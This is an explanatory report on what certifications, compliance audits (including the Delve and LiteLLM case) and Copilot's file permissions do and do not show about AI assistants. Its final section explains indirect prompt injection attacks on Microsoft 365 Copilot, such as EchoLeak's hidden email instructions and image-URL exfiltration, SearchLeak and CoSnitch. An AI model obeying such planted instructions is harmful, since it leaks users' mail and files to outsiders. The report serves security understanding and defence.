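An employee who knows that corporate security audits are mostly about protecting systems and information can interpret a data-protection seal correctly. If she thinks the auditor also checked the AI's answers, the seal could lead her to rely on them too much.

OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews about AI certification with 15 experts and 15 lay users. The lay users saw a certificate as a clear reason for trust. The experts were more sceptical, and their trust depended on how robust the certification process was. Both groups wanted independent certifiers, and few people in either wanted private companies to do the certifying. Experts wanted the checks repeated whenever the system changed, while lay users preferred yearly checks.

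The experts' preference makes more sense for products such as Copilot and U-M GPT, whose models can change while the name stays the same. The Swiss label that Scharowski and colleagues used is valid for three years, with two audits in that time. A vendor could replace its model soon after an audit and keep the label for many months before anyone examined the new model.

There is only indirect evidence on whether people read a data-protection seal as a statement about accuracy. The clearest sign that they might is a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor, which Tausch and colleagues describe. It examined WebTrust, a seal that offered assurance about an online shop's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw it expected better products, although the seal did not cover product quality. Houston and Taylor called this an expectation gap.

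Pfeuffer describes her earlier experiment with 102 participants, in which a similar label rated only data security and privacy. The better the rating, the more people trusted the AI product, the less anxious they felt about it and the more they would pay for it. They may have concluded that a product with good data protection was also good in other ways. But it is reasonable to care about privacy in a voice assistant that listens in the kitchen, so people could have trusted it more without believing it gave better answers.

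In the 12 interviews by Scharowski and colleagues, labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about the model's performance were harder to address. This suggests that at least some people distinguish between how a system protects their data and how well the model performs, as the respondents at Michigan did. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people understood verification seals the least, even though verification was what they wanted most. People may well want assurance that the system works without knowing which seals provide it.

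Researchers could test whether users treat a data-protection seal as evidence of accuracy by showing the seal to some participants and asking everyone how many of the system's next 100 answers will be right. A higher estimate from those who saw the seal would mean that they had. Whether they were wrong depends on how accurate products with and without the seal actually are.

### Labels that give an accuracy score

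A label can also report an AI system's accuracy. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI*, using a simulated "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad. Participants worked on three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. A system's quality depended on its accuracy score and its data quality score, which represented how well it would cope with new cases. Some participants saw neither score, and others saw only the accuracy score. In the market with the most lemons, another group saw both.

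Participants who saw no scores used AI too little when lemons (low-quality AI systems) were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little from experience. Those who saw the accuracy score avoided lemons at high rates. They didn't delegate more often, but they chose better systems when they delegated. This benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it shrank when lemons dominated the market.

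People who saw both scores avoided the low-quality systems, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Their results were around 20% worse than if they had delegated every decision.

Unlike most of the seal experiments, this one measured what people did. The accuracy score was also more useful than a general seal because it concerned the quality people needed and differed between systems. But the employee in the purchasing department uses the assistant her employer chose instead of choosing from ten, so the comparison would be most useful to whoever signs the contract with the vendor. If that person has only a report on the vendor's data security, they know as little about the accuracy of the assistant's answers as the participants who saw no scores.

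## Compliance reports that buyers relied on: Delve and LiteLLM

The buyer of an AI assistant can't inspect the vendor's servers, so they ask for its compliance documents. In the United States they usually ask for a SOC 2 report, and in Europe often for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Some AI vendors also hold a certificate for a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a start-up that prepared companies for such audits, of fabricating evidence. Delve had arranged the certifications of LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting software to language models. Five days after the accusation, attackers put malware into LiteLLM.

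### What an auditor signs

A SOC 2 report covers a company's controls, the safeguards it says it has in place, such as closing departing employees' accounts within a day. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for evaluating them, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report includes security, and the company chooses which others to add. The company describes its own system, lists its own controls and pays for the audit. An independent accountant designs tests, examines the evidence and signs an opinion. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months.

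The accountant can note exceptions in a SOC 2 report, so a buyer who asks only whether a vendor "has SOC 2" may miss the most useful part. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains in a Journal of Accountancy podcast why the report isn't a certification.

ISO publishes the ISO 27001 standard, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates. A certificate covers how a company manages information security: whether it identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The company pays the certification body for the audit.

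ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. A company has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people. The standard's controls also cover the quality and origin of data, testing before release, monitoring afterward and information for users. Neither of the other two requires a company to consider what happens when its model is wrong. But the company sets its own test criteria, so an assistant that misreads one contract in ten could meet them if the company had documented that error rate as acceptable.

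| Document | What the auditor examines | Closest it comes to the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Controls that the company lists, against the AICPA's criteria | Optional category on whether processing is complete and accurate |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Management of information security | Protection of the data that the model uses |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Management of AI development and use | Whether the company tests and monitors its AI systems |

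None of these audits measures how often a particular model answers correctly. Even in SOC 2's optional processing integrity category, the accountant judges the system against the company's own commitments. Microsoft's application card for Copilot, for example, gives no error rate to test against. Auditors also don't normally send an assistant hostile emails to see whether it obeys them. At most, they check that somebody ran such a test and dealt with the results.

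The SOC 2 criteria are also older than the products. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, the current version dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, with guidance revised in 2022. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has proposed an update, which KPMG expects to cover emerging technologies such as AI. A criterion requiring vendors to test their models would still help a buyer only a little unless the report included the test results.

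### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve sold software that it promised would get companies through their audits in days. DeepDelver, who says they work for a former client, made the accusations in the article *Delve* (2026). DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence, and that audit firms then signed them. Delve also allegedly gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place.

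The main evidence is a set of leaked draft reports, 494 of them for SOC 2. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of those. All 259 Type II reports stated that certain controls could not be tested because the client had not suffered a security incident, made a significant change to key roles or lost a customer.

The text almost certainly came from a template rather than 259 separate investigations. If each company had only a 5% chance of losing a customer during its review period, the probability that none of them did would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 590,000.

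Using a template isn't necessarily fraud. Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. A draft might contain default wording that an auditor later corrects, but DeepDelver says the auditors signed that wording unchanged. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would be the best way to settle this. If the signed reports have the same results as the drafts, the template defence is weak. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a Journal of Accountancy article that doesn't name Delve, says the AICPA treats audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests as breaches of professional standards.

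Delve denies wrongdoing. "We have never signed an audit report," the company wrote in a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, adding that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. That could be true even if, as alleged, the auditors signed what Delve had written. According to Observatorio Global, Delve also blamed a malicious actor who it said had bought its service under false pretences and taken internal data. The Tech reported that, in a video on 3 April, the founders called the articles a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. By then the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways".

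DeepDelver is anonymous and has a grievance, but also admits in the article that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when customers received false answers based on them. People rarely invent such damaging admissions about themselves. Other clients' reactions are weaker evidence. Gazetteer SF contacted all 11 clients named in the article, and none of those who replied stood by Delve, but a company has good reason to distance itself from a scandal whether or not the accusations are true. Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the accusations remain unproven.

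### Why buyers accepted the reports

DeepDelver's account is also a rare description of how a company came to trust a compliance vendor. Delve first quoted the company $15,000 for SOC 2. When Delve learned the company was considering a competitor, it cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testers, it would have paid them only $30 an hour and left nothing for either audit.

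DeepDelver sees many warning signs in hindsight, but at the time the company wanted to finish quickly and was reassured by Delve's repeated mentions of its well-known clients. Stewart described a similar transfer of trust between linked websites, though here a list of customers took the place of the link. Well-known clients are some evidence of quality if they examined the vendor first, but if each of them also relied on the others, a list of a hundred clients might represent only one or two proper checks.

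DeepDelver writes that Delve's own chatbot warned more than half the time that the evidence in the platform wasn't sufficient. But Delve's staff said that no client had ever failed an audit, and the client company believed them. The chatbot's surroundings may have led people to trust it too little.

Another of Delve's AI tools filled in security questionnaires from the company's policies and answered about 70% of the questions. The policies mentioned a penetration test that had never happened, so the answers did too. The answers matched their sources, which is what a groundedness test checks, but the sources were false.

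Quite a few customers of DeepDelver's company ticked a box without opening its SOC 2 report. Others asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals as a result. One company's recollections can't establish how common either response is, but they suggest that a buyer could have discovered the problem by asking for a single document. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by the law firm Jackson Lewis, warns buyers against treating a SOC 2 report as a box to tick.

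### The malware in LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models through one piece of software and tracks what they spend. Developers downloaded it up to 3.4 million times a day, according to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026). Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that Delve was responsible for LiteLLM's SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications.

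Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* explains that the attack began on 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security weaknesses. LiteLLM's release process ran Trivy automatically without specifying a version, so it used the malicious one. That version stole a token for publishing LiteLLM releases on PyPI, the public library from which developers install Python software.

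The attackers used the token on 24 March. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) dates the first malicious release to 10:39 UTC and says both affected versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Xygeni puts the exposure at about five and a half hours, apparently because it counts the time until PyPI deleted the files at around 16:00. The malware ran on installation, collected passwords and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers (PyPI, 2026). A researcher at FutureSearch discovered it after a bug in the malware crashed his machine.

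TechCrunch noted that LiteLLM's website still displayed its two certifications on 25 March. TechInformed reported that by 30 March LiteLLM had begun recertification with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors to validate its controls, though it had not yet named them. Changing providers was a sensible precaution whether or not Delve had done anything wrong, so the switch isn't an admission that the old certifications were false.

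Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, said that the compromised software had affected it, and contractors whose data it held filed five lawsuits against it within a week. *Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach* (Newsham and Rollet, 2026) reports that one of the suits also seeks to hold Delve and LiteLLM's maker, Berrie AI, liable. Law360 lists that case, *White et al v. Mercor.io Corporation et al*, in the Northern District of Texas on 5 April 2026. Compliance Hub's review of the lawsuits that month noted that the claims were unproven and that no court had found any defendant liable.

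The plaintiffs allege that Delve produced at least 494 fabricated reports. DeepDelver counted exactly the same number of SOC 2 drafts, so the lawsuit probably isn't independent evidence. The lawsuit also depends partly on LiteLLM's certifications having reassured users such as Mercor. That may be hard to prove, because developers can install LiteLLM with one command without looking at a certificate, and thousands of systems fetched the malicious versions automatically. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that did rely on a flawed certification may be liable for it themselves.

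### Would a sound audit have prevented the attack?

A good auditor could have found the weakness, because controlling who and what can read a publishing token is ordinary access control, and approving new versions of outside tools is ordinary change management. After the attack, LiteLLM made changes that an auditor could have recommended a year earlier. Its *Security Update* (2026) announced a new release process with isolated environments and stricter separation between steps. LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones.

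An ordinary SOC 2 audit would have been less likely to do so. The accountant tests the controls on the company's list, and a typical list might include "we scan our software for vulnerabilities". LiteLLM did scan its software, and the attackers got in through the scanner, Trivy. An audit also covers past activity. Trivy had been compromised for only five days, so an auditor who examined LiteLLM's tools in February would have found nothing wrong with it. Attackers also published malware in another package, telnyx, after the same exposure.

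A sound audit would probably have made the attack on LiteLLM somewhat less likely, but it could easily have missed the unprotected token. Nothing published about the incident shows that false evidence from Delve, if there was any, caused it.

Even an accurate report would have been no guide to the models behind LiteLLM. The gateway passes a question to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or another company and returns the answer. If the purchasing department's assistant ran through LiteLLM, every control could work as described and the model could still change ninety days to sixty. Stricter auditing would reduce false reports, but it wouldn't stop buyers from treating an accurate one as evidence about the model. It could even make that mistake more tempting, because the report would deserve more trust on the subjects it does cover.

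The Delve case contains no evidence that any buyer made this second mistake. In DeepDelver's account, the buyers asked about security and received poor information about it. The closest evidence is the old WebTrust experiment, in which shoppers expected better products from a shop whose seal covered only its business and security practices.

### When the worst vendors want the certificate most

Edelman's study of TRUSTe's privacy seal shows how a genuine certificate can become a bad sign. By his figures, the odds of being untrustworthy were about 2.2 times as high for sites with the seal as for sites without it, though nearly 95% of sealed sites were trustworthy. This is adverse selection, because a seal that is easy to get appeals most to sites that have trouble earning trust in other ways.

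Suppose that 800 of 1,000 vendors are careful and 200 are careless, and that half of each group applies to a strict certifier, which passes every careful applicant and a fifth of the careless ones. It certifies 400 careful vendors and 20 careless ones, so fewer than 5% of certified vendors are careless, compared with 31% of uncertified vendors.

Now suppose the certifier passes everyone. Careful vendors have less reason to pay for a badge that proves nothing, so only 30% of them apply, while 80% of the careless ones do. That produces 240 careful certified vendors and 160 careless ones. The share of careless vendors is now 40% among those with the certificate and under 7% among those without. More generally, a certificate counts against a vendor whenever

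share of careless vendors that apply × share of those that pass > share of careful vendors that apply × share of those that pass

SOC 2 differs from a voluntary web seal because large customers demand it from nearly every software vendor. McKenzie, in *Delve into compliance theatre*, argues that compliance regimes spread from firm to firm by design, which created demand for cheap compliance. If careful and careless vendors all need a report, having one doesn't distinguish them. But vendors choose their own auditors, and a careless vendor has more reason to pick the fastest and least demanding. The auditor's name may therefore be better evidence of a vendor's care than the report's existence. Researchers could test this by grouping vendors by auditor and comparing how often each group suffers a breach.

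The AICPA has begun to look for copied audits. Its reviewers, accountants who check other accountants' work, often can't detect copying from a single file, so the new guidance suggests comparing several, often about five, in higher-risk cases. If half of a firm's reports came from a template, a reviewer who picked five at random would have an 81% chance of finding at least two copies. If only a fifth did, the chance would be 26%. This should catch a firm that copies most of its work, but one that copies only for its least demanding clients would have a good chance of escaping.

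### What audits are good for

Without audits, buyers would have to inspect every vendor themselves. If a vendor has 300 business customers and each spends 40 hours examining its security, that is 12,000 hours of work, much of it repeated. Few vendors would let 300 outside teams look through their systems, and doing so would itself be a security risk. One auditor can do the work once and share the results with every customer.

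An honest audit also catches common problems. DeepDelver's company had laptops without disk encryption. It had never practised restoring its backups or fixed its vulnerabilities, although the public security page that Delve hosted for it listed both as done. An accountant who asked for the record of the last backup test would have found there wasn't one. These failings matter when a vendor holds a customer's contracts and email, and an employee using the vendor's assistant can't see such failings.

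The original SOC 2 process was expensive and slow, as Corporate Compliance Insights observes, and much of the expense came from an independent review of the evidence. A buyer can check that this review was done properly by reading the full report, confirming the auditor's licence and asking for one or two of the underlying documents. Compliance Hub recommends particular scrutiny when a vendor obtained several certifications together for under $15,000 in less than 60 days.

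A buyer can check accuracy much more easily than security. The purchasing department can't walk through the vendor's data centre, but it can ask the assistant a hundred questions about the company's contracts and compare the answers with the signed copies. If five answers are wrong, the true error rate on similar questions is probably between 2% and 11%. That range is wide, but the test takes only a day or two and measures the accuracy of the model's answers, which no compliance report does.

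## File permissions in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Unlike an audit, which covers a past period, a company's file permissions apply every time someone asks its AI assistant a question. Microsoft promises that Copilot will show people only content they already have permission to open, and as far as anyone has reported, it mostly does. But an employer who relies on this promise can still misjudge what staff will find, and the promise doesn't cover whether Copilot's answers are correct. Both problems arise even when no outsider is trying to trick the system.

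### From a question to an answer

Before Copilot sends a question to the language model, it searches for related material to include. According to Microsoft, the search covers an index of the company's documents and Microsoft Graph, a service that connects the company's mail, chats, calendars and files. Copilot consults both again after the model responds, then returns the answer to the app.

The index makes this search more powerful than the old search box. A keyword search for "notice period" finds documents that contain those words. Copilot's index also represents text as vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. In Microsoft's example, a user looks for a colleague's email praising a vendor's design work, and the search also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed". Similarly, a question about getting out of a contract could lead to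 a clause headed "Termination".

Microsoft builds one such index for the whole organisation from the text files in SharePoint, its service for storing and sharing documents. Administrators can exclude a site from the index but can't switch the index off. A document appears in somebody's results only if that person already has access to it. Microsoft says in its help pages that "your permissions are always enforced."

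### A salary file open to everyone

Suppose somebody in human resources at a company with 2,000 employees saves a salary spreadsheet in a SharePoint folder without noticing that the folder is open to "Everyone except external users", a built-in group that includes all staff. Every employee can now open the spreadsheet, but hardly any of them know it exists. Microsoft warns administrators about this kind of mistake, because people don't always check a folder's permissions before uploading a file.

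people who see the file = people who may open it × share who go looking × share of those who find it

If 10% of the 2,000 employees with permission to open the spreadsheet look for pay information in a year, that is 200 people. If one in a hundred of them finds the spreadsheet by browsing folders, two people will see it. If Copilot finds it for a quarter of them, 50 will. In both cases 2,000 people have permission to open the file, and Microsoft's promise covers only who has permission.

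If almost nobody could find the human resources file before Copilot, years without a complaint are very weak evidence that its permissions were sound, though the department might have cited them as such. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that when Copilot arrived, permissions in many companies were "an unmanaged jungle" and security depended on obscurity. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* gives the similar example of a finance analyst who could always have opened a spreadsheet of bonuses but had never looked for it.

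If human resources had instead created a link that works for anyone in the company, Copilot would not have shown the file to all 2,000 people. Microsoft explains that creating such a link does not give anyone access. A person gains access by opening the link or, in some cases, by receiving it directly in an email or chat. In a poll by Orchestry, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, more than half of respondents thought that everyone gained access as soon as the link was created. People can therefore overestimate what Copilot will reveal as well as underestimate it.

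### How common is over-sharing?

On 1 December 2026, the technology adviser Kyler Cheatham posted a TikTok sketch about an employee, Brenda, who asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. Brenda is fictional, but the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury, who says his company has seen many cases of AI agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it.

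Bargury's company, Zenity, sells software for monitoring AI agents, and he names no customers and gives no count in the article. His explanation is more useful. He argues that companies assumed the effort of searching would deter curious staff, but that an AI agent doesn't get tired or frustrated.

Microsoft calls over-sharing one of the most common risks organisations face when deploying Copilot. The available measurements come mainly from companies that sell protection against it. Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) draws on nearly 10 billion files and other cloud resources at 1,000 organisations. According to CPABC's *Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI's Impact on Data Security*, Varonis found that Copilot exposed sensitive files to all employees at 90% of organisations, with more than 25,000 sensitive folders exposed on average. Scanning real systems gives better evidence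 than asking managers. But Varonis sells data security, so it has a reason to define "sensitive" broadly, and organisations that let a security company scan their files may not be typical.

TechRadar (2025) reports a finding by Concentric AI, another data security company, that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025. The figure is based on Concentric's own customers. Access to a confidential record isn't necessarily a leak, since employees such as payroll clerks may need to ask Copilot about confidential records as part of their work.

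The other figure is an average of 802,000 files at risk per organisation, which Stone (2025) presents in *2026 Microsoft Copilot Security Concerns Explained* as a measure of Copilot's dangers. Concentric AI took the number from its 2022 report, which predates Copilot's launch in March 2023. The figure supports the view that over-sharing is older than Copilot, but it can't measure anything Copilot did. It also includes files at risk through sharing links, and Copilot would not show some of these files to an employee who had never opened the link.

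A report by Thales, which sells data security, found that only 34% of organisations knew where all their data was (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data*). A company that doesn't know where its salary files are can hardly check who has permission to open them.

These figures measure what staff could see or what Copilot accessed, not how many employees learned something they shouldn't have. A company could estimate that number from its own records by sampling Copilot's answers, picking out those based on files the user had never opened before, and asking the files' owners whether they would have shared them with that user.

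### The confidential-email fault

An employer can also stop Copilot from using material that the user is allowed to read. Staff or software put a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" on an email or file, and the employer sets a data loss prevention rule for that label. Microsoft says that Copilot may then list the item among its citations but cannot use its contents. For emails, the rule applies only to those sent since 1 January 2025. The email protection was still fairly new at the start of 2026. A Microsoft notice reposted in itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025) dates its introduction to between June and September 2025.

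On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that the rule was not working for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service notice of 3 February, CW1226324, in which the company attributes the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from those folders. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix, which it expected to complete by the 24th. The fault lasted nearly three weeks after the first report for some customers, and probably longer for others. It is unclear whether it was as old as the rule or came from a later change.

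Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). That is plausible, since the user had written the emails. But TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objects that the question was whether the AI had permission to process them, and that the employer's rule denied it that permission. Microsoft therefore broke its promise about labels, even if it kept the one about user permissions.

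Stone writes that documents produced with Copilot don't consistently inherit the labels of their sources. An employee could ask for a summary of her week, receive two lines from a confidential email and paste them into an unlabelled report for the whole department. She was allowed to read the email, but without its label, her colleagues wouldn't know to be careful with what the summary took from it.

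This protection is unusually easy to test. After the fix, a writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. An employer could repeat the test on several folders after each major update, which would take a few minutes.

### A permitted file can be wrong

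Brenda also had reason to ask whether the file was right. The name "Final V3" suggests at least two earlier versions, and management might have decided to keep her in a later one. Copilot's permission check would have let her see V3 whether or not management had since abandoned it.

The notice period shows how the check can even contribute to a wrong answer. Suppose the company has three files that could match the employee's question:

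| File | Notice period | May she open it? | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft in the purchasing department's folder | 60 days | Yes | No |
| Signed contract on the legal department's site | 90 days | No | Yes |
| Contract with another supplier | 30 days | Yes | No |

Copilot follows every file permission, so it leaves out the signed contract, which the user can't open, and answers "sixty days" from the draft. Its link leads to a genuine company document. A lawyer with access to the signed contract could ask the same question and get "ninety days."

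The index doesn't solve this problem. A draft and a signed contract may differ by a single number, so their vectors will be very close together, and that similarity doesn't show which one is in force. Microsoft warns in its help pages that Copilot can give outdated answers from an earlier version of a file, and advises users to point it to the right version when several exist. This advice helps only users who know about the other versions. The purchasing employee can't see the signed contract and may assume the draft is the only version.

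Better file management can improve both security and accuracy. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026), a presentation by two Microsoft employees, recommends finding stale and ownerless content partly because doing so improves Copilot's responses. Microsoft also links accurate responses to data that is "well governed, current, and appropriately shared". If a company archives old drafts while it reviews permissions, its careful permissions are some evidence that Copilot's answers will be better.

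But a company can also make answers worse by fixing permissions. Microsoft offers a setting that hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. If the company uses it on the legal department's site, even a lawyer with access to the signed contract may get an answer based on the draft. Microsoft blurs the difference between security and accuracy when it promises, in describing the index, that "users can trust that their searches are relevant, accurate, and secure".

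### Companies that held back

Many employers did not consider Microsoft's promise sufficient. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders published in July 2026. Two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over concerns that it could expose confidential data. Three-quarters of top executives had ordered a delay, compared with 60% of managers. CoreView, which ran the survey, sells software for securing and managing Microsoft 365, so it benefits from such concerns.

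The headline figure is also higher than the survey's details support. Two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled, and 73% of those gave the exposure of confidential information as the reason, which is about 49% of all organisations surveyed. "Delayed or cancelled" could mean anything from a two-week pause to a permanent refusal. Paid licences meanwhile rose from the 15 million that Microsoft 365 for IT Pros reported in February to more than 30 million in the results that Redmond cites, though that is still under 7% of Microsoft 365 users.

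Still, widespread hesitation is plausible. Microsoft (2025) also described it in an invitation to its partners, warning that trust is lost when users accidentally come across confidential data, which often forces IT departments to slow or pause deployment. Although these companies already kept their mail and files with Microsoft, they did not accept its assistant without further checks.

CoreView attributes much of the hesitation to earlier security incidents involving Microsoft 365. If that is right, distrust of the infrastructure spread to the assistant, which would be reasonable because Copilot relies on the same permissions and accounts. Comparing how often organisations with and without such incidents delayed Copilot would help test CoreView's explanation.

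However, a security chief could delay Copilot for six months for fear of leaks and still believe nearly everything it wrote. Someone with that fear assumes that Copilot is fairly good at finding things, since an assistant that usually retrieved the wrong spreadsheet would be less likely to reveal everyone's salary.

The delay could even increase employees' trust in the answers, because those who see the company approve the assistant after months of work may not know that the review covered only access. A company that has paused its rollout could also use the time to test answers by asking the same questions from employee accounts with different permissions and comparing the results with the documents currently in effect.

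## Prompt injection attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

When Copilot looks for material to answer an employee's question, it also searches her inbox, where almost anyone can put text. An outsider with no permission to open company files can send her an email containing instructions for the assistant. If the model follows them, it does so with her access to mail, chats and documents. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the assistant directly. Researchers have demonstrated it against Copilot repeatedly since 2025, and most of their attacks didn't need to bypass any file permissions.

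### Instructions and data in one text

When the purchasing employee asks about the notice period, Copilot sends the model a single text that combines Microsoft's standing instructions, her question and whatever the search retrieved. The model continues that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has no separate channel for instructions. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in the agency's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models don't enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

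SQL injection is a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. A vulnerable website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command for its database, so a visitor who types a command can make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this reliably by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from other text. In David C's example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him.

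The hidden line could be white text on a white background, as Microsoft (2025) explains when describing its defences. The attack works even in a plain text file.

A model shouldn't ignore every instruction it finds in an email, because many are harmless and useful. If a colleague writes "please disregard the figures in my last message", a good summary should take that into account. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it affects security, for example by making the model send out data or take an action the user didn't intend.

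### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority because someone with less authority tricked it. The idea is much older than language models. Suppose a backup program is allowed to read every file on a company's server, and any employee can ask it to copy a folder. A clerk who can't open the payroll folder asks the program to copy it into his own. If the program checks only its own permissions, it gives him the payroll files. The remedy is to check the clerk's permissions instead.

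Copilot already does this, since it searches only what the user is allowed to open. But in an injection the user is the purchasing employee, who is allowed to open everything the attacker wants. To stop the attack, the check would have to use the permissions of whoever wrote the instruction. The model receives the email and her question as one text, so it can't reliably tell which of them it is acting on. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that developers can reduce the risk but can't remove it.

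The attacker also needs a way to get the data out. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the programmer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a route for sending data out. A mail assistant has the first two by design, so blocking the route out is often the only fix that leaves the product useful.

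### From EchoLeak to ReLeak

Most of the researchers who found the best-known flaws work for security software companies, which have a reason to make each flaw sound alarming. Microsoft has an incentive to downplay them, but it has acknowledged and fixed all the flaws in this table.

| Attack | What the user had to do | What could leak | Microsoft's fix | Known real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a question | Internal files and messages | May 2025 | None |
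| SearchLeak | Click a link to a real Microsoft address | Emails, login codes, meeting details, files | June 2026 | None at disclosure |
| ChatMate | Have Copilot process a malicious document | The user's Microsoft 365 data | June 2026 | Unclear |
| CoSnitch (consumer Copilot only) | Click a crafted link | Data from connected apps | August 2026 | None |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Ask Copilot a question | Confidential data from emails | September and November 2026 | None |

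EchoLeak, an attack that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, began with an email worded like ordinary business correspondence. The employee who received it didn't have to open it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that when she later asked Copilot about a sensitive subject, it retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. Copilot then put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Her app requested the image automatically, and the request carried the details to the attacker.

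Microsoft had three safeguards against this. A classifier was supposed to recognise emails that contained instructions for the assistant, but it missed this one. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link. The app would load images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch material from elsewhere. The approved list was based on the assumption that a request to a Microsoft address was safe, and the attacker used that trust to reach their own server.

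Reddy and Gujral base their analysis on Aim's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the flaw. Microsoft's advisory is better evidence. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) quotes its warning that an unauthorised attacker could disclose information over a network. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May.

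Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how one click on a link could expose an employee's emails, private files and one-time login codes. The link carried a request that Copilot's search treated as the employee's own. The Next Web points out that tools that screen links were unlikely to flag it because it led to a genuine microsoft.com address. An employee who checked the address before clicking would also have found nothing wrong with it.

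WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reports that the data left through Bing's image service and that there was no public evidence of active exploitation at disclosure. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that the flaw let an unauthorised attacker obtain information.

CoSnitch relied on the same assumption in the consumer version of Copilot. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* describes a crafted link that could run an attacker's requests in the victim's logged-in session. An attacker could also tamper with the assistant's memory, according to the United Nations University. The altered entries could steer its answers until the user reviewed and reset the memory. CoSnitch did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

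Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix eight months later. Microsoft's advisory credits three people with finding it: one at Varonis, one at Microsoft and one with no stated employer. If they worked independently, a criminal could probably have found it too.

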